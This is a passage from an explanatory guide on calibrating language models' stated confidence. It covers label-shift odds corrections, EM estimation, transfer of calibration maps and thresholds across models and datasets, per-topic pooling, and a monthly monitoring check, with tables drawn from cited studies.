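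Khan and Misri advise against copying a correction from one version of a model to another. They retrained their classifier 30 times, and for questions with three to five options, the new versions needed temperatures between 1.03 and 2.08 times those stored during their training. *Shared Experience, Separate Learning* (2026) is more encouraging. Its confidence estimator kept an ECE between 0.092 and 0.119 when moved between training stages of a model. However, that estimator is a trained companion model rather than a map from a single number, and it transferred less consistently to some models trained by another method.

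The map depends on the grading rule used to fit it. Lin and colleagues graded code fixes either by whether they matched the reference exactly or by whether they brought the code any closer to it. A map fitted under the first rule estimates the probability of a much rarer event than one fitted under the second. When Afrin and Shihab replaced their grading rule for summaries with a word-overlap cut-off, only 32.5% of the grades stayed the same.

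### A worked case: accuracy falls from 0.60 to 0.30

Suppose customers start asking harder questions and the office's overall accuracy halves. The map still gives 0.625 to an answer stated at 90%. To find the right value, the office can assume that right and wrong answers each keep their old distribution of stated confidence, and that only the proportions of right and wrong answers have changed. Statisticians call this label shift, and *Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update* (2026) defines it formally.

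The odds of a probability $p$ are $p/(1-p)$. By Bayes' theorem, the odds that an answer at level $c$ is right are the overall odds times $P(c \mid \text{right})/P(c \mid \text{wrong})$. Label shift leaves that ratio alone, so

$$\text{new odds at } c = \text{old odds at } c \times \frac{\text{new overall odds}}{\text{old overall odds}}.$$

The old odds at 90% are 0.625/0.375 = 1.667. The overall odds fall from 0.6/0.4 = 1.5 to 0.3/0.7 = 0.429, which is 0.286 times as large. The new odds are therefore 1.667 × 0.286 = 0.476, and the new probability is 0.476/1.476, or about 0.32.

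Counting gives the same result. In the labelled set, 20 of the 36 right answers and 12 of the 24 wrong ones had a stated confidence of 90 or 95. Of 1,000 new answers, 300 are right and 700 wrong. At the same rates, about 167 right and 350 wrong answers fall in that block, so the fraction right is 167/517, or 0.32.

The last column of the table is instead for the case where the model states each confidence as often as before, but its accuracy halves at every level.

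| Stated confidence | Old map | Label shift | Accuracy halves at every level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 or 70 | 0.400 | 0.16 | 0.20 |
| 80 | 0.500 | 0.22 | 0.25 |
| 90 or 95 | 0.625 | 0.32 | 0.31 |
| 100 | 0.875 | 0.67 | 0.44 |

The choice of assumption hardly matters for most answers, but it matters for those with a stated confidence of 100%. With a threshold of 0.6, the office would pass these answers on if it assumed label shift and check them otherwise.

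The stated confidences can be used to test the label shift assumption without grading any answers. Under label shift, the share of answers at 100% should drop from 13% to about 9%, and the share at 50% or 70% should rise from 17% to 21%. If these shares have not changed, the assumption is wrong. Detecting changes this small takes well over 100 new answers.

Label shift also leaves the AUROC unchanged, since the confidence distributions for right and wrong answers stay the same. In Shen's results, the AUROC for Qwen2.5-14B is roughly stable, at 0.655 on ARC and 0.629 on TruthfulQA. For Gemma3-12B it is 0.509 on ARC and 0.640 on TruthfulQA, a difference too large to be chance. Questions that invite a common misconception may well change which errors a model states confidently, and the odds calculation cannot account for that.

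### Correcting without any new grades

The odds calculation needs the new overall accuracy, which the expectation–maximization (EM) algorithm can estimate from the stated confidences alone. EM starts from a guess, applies the odds correction to every new answer, takes the average corrected probability as its next guess, and repeats until the guess barely changes.

In *Typed Decision Models under Prevalence Shift and Label Budgets* (2026), EM combined with a form of temperature scaling gave the lowest calibration error for most systems when the label proportions shifted in simulation, which is the situation EM was designed for. Afrin and Shihab tested EM on real shifts between eight kinds of task, such as mathematics, summaries and code. It raised the Brier score by 0.023 on average, and 49% of the corrected sets scored worse than they had with the raw confidences. EM did help in their simulations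 of pure label shift, so it probably failed on the real shifts because it assumes that only the label proportions change.

They also prove that no method can guarantee calibration from ungraded answers without such an assumption. Suppose a model states the same confidence for every new answer. The ungraded data look the same whether a quarter or three quarters of the answers are right, so any method must return the same probability in both cases, and that probability is off by at least 0.25 in one of them.

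### Maps moved between datasets and models

Ma and colleagues fitted maps to the token probabilities of Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3-4B on GSM8K and the harder GSMHard, then used each map elsewhere without refitting. The table gives the ECE for isotonic regression.

| Map fitted on | Used on | No map | Moved map | Map fitted on the target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, GSM8K | Llama, GSMHard | 0.622 | 0.413 | 0.064 |
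| Llama, GSMHard | Llama, GSM8K | 0.166 | 0.355 | 0.056 |
| Qwen, GSM8K | Qwen, GSMHard | 0.298 | 0.264 | 0.077 |
| Qwen, GSMHard | Qwen, GSM8K | 0.062 | 0.304 | 0.019 |
| Qwen, GSM8K | Llama, GSM8K | 0.166 | 0.624 | 0.056 |
| Llama, GSM8K | Qwen, GSM8K | 0.062 | 0.062 | 0.019 |
| Qwen, GSMHard | Llama, GSMHard | 0.622 | 0.095 | 0.064 |
| Llama, GSMHard | Qwen, GSMHard | 0.298 | 0.113 | 0.077 |

Maps fitted on the easier problems helped on the harder ones because both sets needed a downward correction. The correction was too small, however, and left Llama with an error of 0.413. Maps fitted on the harder problems made far too large a correction on the easier ones, and both models ended up worse than with no map. The maps were fitted on at least 919 labels, so too few labels cannot explain these failures.

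The worst result came from applying Qwen's map to Llama on GSM8K, which raised the ECE by 0.458. The published ECE and Brier score both match a map that gave nearly every Llama answer a probability of 0.20, although 82.4% of those answers were right. Qwen's token probabilities are nearly all close to 1, so Llama's slightly lower ones probably fell at the low end of Qwen's map. On GSMHard, where Llama got 35% right, the same map lowered the ECE from 0.622 to 0.150, but only because a constant 0.20 happened to be closer to Llama's accuracy there, not because the map was more informative.

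Other experiments found milder effects. *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (2026) applied Platt maps fitted on one dataset to another, using three datasets, and reported improvements for every pair. *Shared Doubt* (2026) transferred confidence estimators between languages and found that calibration transferred best when the model's accuracy was similar in both, as the odds calculation would suggest.

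Khan and Misri fitted temperatures on six of their seven sets of questions and tested them on the seventh. The average error over groups fell from 0.143 to 0.099, though the error rose on two of the seven sets. When the fitting and test questions came from the same sets, the average error was 0.073. They also put the questions into capital letters, which cut accuracy from 68% to 50% and raised the error from 0.170 to 0.260. A map fitted on the normal text lowered that error to 0.169, and a map fitted on the capitalized text lowered it to 0.116.

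### Thresholds move even less well

Shen chose thresholds that kept errors below 20% on the ARC science questions, then applied them to TruthfulQA. All five models tested exceeded the limit.

| Model | Answers passed on | Error rate among them | Error rate without deferral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 99.8% | 30.8% | 30.8% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 99.8% | 21.3% | 21.5% |
| Llama3.1-8B | 95.9% | 49.6% | 49.3% |
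| Gemma3-4B | 14.4% | 50.6% | 58.8% |
| Gemma3-12B | 99.4% | 32.6% | 32.9% |

Four of the five thresholds let through nearly every answer, even on harder questions, because those models were accurate enough on ARC to need little or no filtering. Fitting a separate temperature for each task brought Gemma3-12B down to 20.9%, but let through only 34.8% of its answers. It let through none of Gemma3-4B's answers and hardly changed the results for the other three models.

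Shen also tested whether different models and tasks can share a temperature, using the 14 combinations of model and task that temperature scaling can correct. A single temperature for all 14 gave a mean ECE of 0.157, one per task gave 0.155, and one per model and task gave 0.072. Shen concludes that knowing the model halves the error, but the comparison doesn't include one temperature per model. That would probably have done poorly too, because the best temperature for Qwen2.5-7B was 0.97 on ARC and 8.94 on TruthfulQA. It is safer to conclude that each combination needs its own map.

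### What sixteen new labels can do

*Are You Sure Your LLM Is Sure?* (2026) notes that maps of this kind typically need labelled data from the questions they will be used on. A small number of labels can be enough. Afrin and Shihab compared maps fitted on 24 labels from another task with maps fitted on 16 labels from the new one. The table covers eight small judge models and 448 moves from one task to another.

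| Map | Average change in Brier score | Moves with a worse score than raw |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature, one other task | −0.147 | 13% |
| Platt, one other task | −0.052 | 34% |
| Isotonic, one other task | −0.078 | 33% |
| Temperature, seven other tasks pooled | −0.163 | 17% |
| Temperature, 16 labels from the new task | −0.171 | 9% |
| Platt, 16 labels from the new task | −0.136 | 12% |

Temperature scaling's success is less impressive than it looks. The raw confidences had an average Brier score of 0.414, and a judge that always stated 50% would have improved this to 0.25 without any labels. A high temperature pushes confidences towards 50%, so it comes close to that score wherever its labels come from.

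The results for stronger judges are better evidence. For four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, the raw score was 0.299. Platt maps from other tasks worsened it by 0.018 on average, while 16 labels from the new task improved it by 0.118. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, maps from other tasks worsened the score by 0.052, and the new labels improved it by 0.052. A map from another task is more likely to make the confidence worse when the raw confidence is already reasonable.

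The office could grade 20 answers to its harder questions and use them only to estimate the new overall accuracy. If 6 are right, the estimate is 0.30, with a 95% interval from 0.12 to 0.54. Applying the odds calculation to both ends of that interval gives a probability of 0.13 to 0.57 that an answer with a stated confidence of 90% or 95% is right. The whole range is below the threshold of 0.6, so the clerk should check these answers. For answers at 100%, the range is 0.39 to 0.85, which includes the threshold, so the office should grade more answers at that level.

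### One map or one per topic

Fitting a separate map for each topic avoids errors that cancel between topics, but leaves fewer labels for each map. Fedorova, Morosini and Podimata (2026), in *Reasoning-Aware Multicalibrated Reliability Predictors for Language Models*, measured the effect of correcting by topic when labels are plentiful. They asked Qwen3-8B whether each of its answers was correct and used the token probability of "True" as the score. They compared one histogram map for all questions with a method that corrects the score within 27 to 42 topics. The last two columns give the root-mean-square calibration error in the worst topic, calculated from the paper's squared errors.

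| Questions | Brier score: raw | One map | By topic | Worst topic: one map | By topic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 0.233 | 0.137 | 0.127 | 0.25 | 0.18 |
| MMLU-Pro | 0.359 | 0.184 | 0.163 | 0.36 | 0.26 |
| TriviaQA | 0.294 | 0.209 | 0.185 | 0.29 | 0.21 |
| PopQA | 0.382 | 0.148 | 0.114 | 0.66 | 0.30 |

The single map achieved 78% to 91% of the total improvement in Brier score, so a small office should start with one map. But in the PopQA row, the map that worked well overall was wrong by about 66 points on one topic.

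Partial pooling is a compromise between the two. Suppose 15 of the office's 60 answers concern amounts and 6 of those are right, while 30 of the other 45 are right. The accuracies are 0.40 and 0.67, but the gap is less than two standard errors. Instead of choosing between 0.40 and the overall 0.60 for questions about amounts, the office can use pseudo-counts again, adding $k$ answers with the overall accuracy $\bar a$ to the topic's $r$ right answers out of $n$:

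$$\hat a = \frac{r + k\,\bar a}{n + k}, \qquad k \approx \frac{\bar a(1-\bar a)}{\tau^2}.$$

$\tau$ is the typical difference between a topic's true accuracy and the overall figure. If that difference is about 15 points, $k$ is 0.24/0.0225, or roughly 10, and the estimate for amounts is (6 + 6)/(15 + 10) = 0.48. The odds calculation then turns the map's 0.625 into 0.51 for questions about amounts, compared with 0.43 if the office estimated the topic's accuracy from the 15 answers alone. As labels accumulate, the topic's own data has more weight in the estimate. The method still assumes label shift, so a topic with a different pattern of confidence will eventually need its own map.

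Lin and colleagues used a cruder version of the idea with their separate Platt maps. For coding tasks that belonged to no cluster, they used the shared map or the raw score instead.

### Keeping the map up to date

Formally proving that a map has failed takes too many labels to be practical. Even with 1,024 labels from the new task, Afrin and Shihab's test detected only 13% of harmful moves. The office needs a check that uses fewer labels, even if it sometimes raises a false alarm.

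1. Fix the prompt, the confidence scale, the grading rule and, if the provider offers one, a dated version of the model. Store all four with the map.
2. Every month, draw 40 answers at random from everything the model has answered, and grade them. The answers that clerks check anyway are not enough, because they leave out the ones the office passes on.
3. Compare the number of right answers with the sum of the corrected probabilities:

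$$z = \frac{\sum_i \bigl(y_i - g(c_i)\bigr)}{\sqrt{\sum_i g(c_i)\bigl(1-g(c_i)\bigr)}}.$$

4. If $z$ is above 2 or below −2, grade another 40 at once. Refit if the second sample misses in the same direction by more than 1.

With the usual mix of confidence levels, the corrected probabilities of 40 answers add up to 24, which is the expected number of right answers, with a standard deviation of about 3. The office would take a second sample if 18 or fewer answers were right, or 30 or more. It would refit the map if the second count was 21 or fewer after a low first count, or 27 or more after a high one. A perfect map would fail both steps in about 1% of checks. The office's map will fail more often because 60 labels determine its average only roughly, and some of those failures will reveal an error that was there from the start.

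A fall in accuracy to 0.30 would almost always trigger a refit at the first check. A fall to 0.50 would do so only about one time in five, so the office should also keep a running total of correct answers. After six months at 0.50, that total would be more than three standard deviations below the expected number.

The overall count can look right while the map is badly wrong. Afrin and Shihab give the example of a score that takes the values 0.25 and 0.75 equally often. If the accuracies at the two values swap, overall accuracy stays at one half, but the map is off by 50 points at each value. The office should therefore also count the correct answers among those above its threshold. About 27 of the 40 answers will have a stated confidence of 90% or more, and 18 of those are expected to be right. If 13 or fewer are right, that should also trigger the second sample.

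Without grading any answers, the office can also track the share of answers at each confidence level and the share of replies without a usable confidence number. A sudden change in either is a reason to grade early. Before changing the model or prompt, the office can run its 60 labelled questions through the new version and grade the replies quickly, because it already knows the right answers.

The kind of refit depends on the cause. If only the difficulty has changed, the office can shift the old map with the odds calculation until it has enough new labels. If the grading rule has changed, it can regrade the old answers. If the model, prompt or scale has changed, the office needs a new labelled set. After a month without an alarm, the office should score the old map on that month's 40 graded answers, then add them to the labelled set and refit. A year of this would increase the number of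 labels from 60 to 540.
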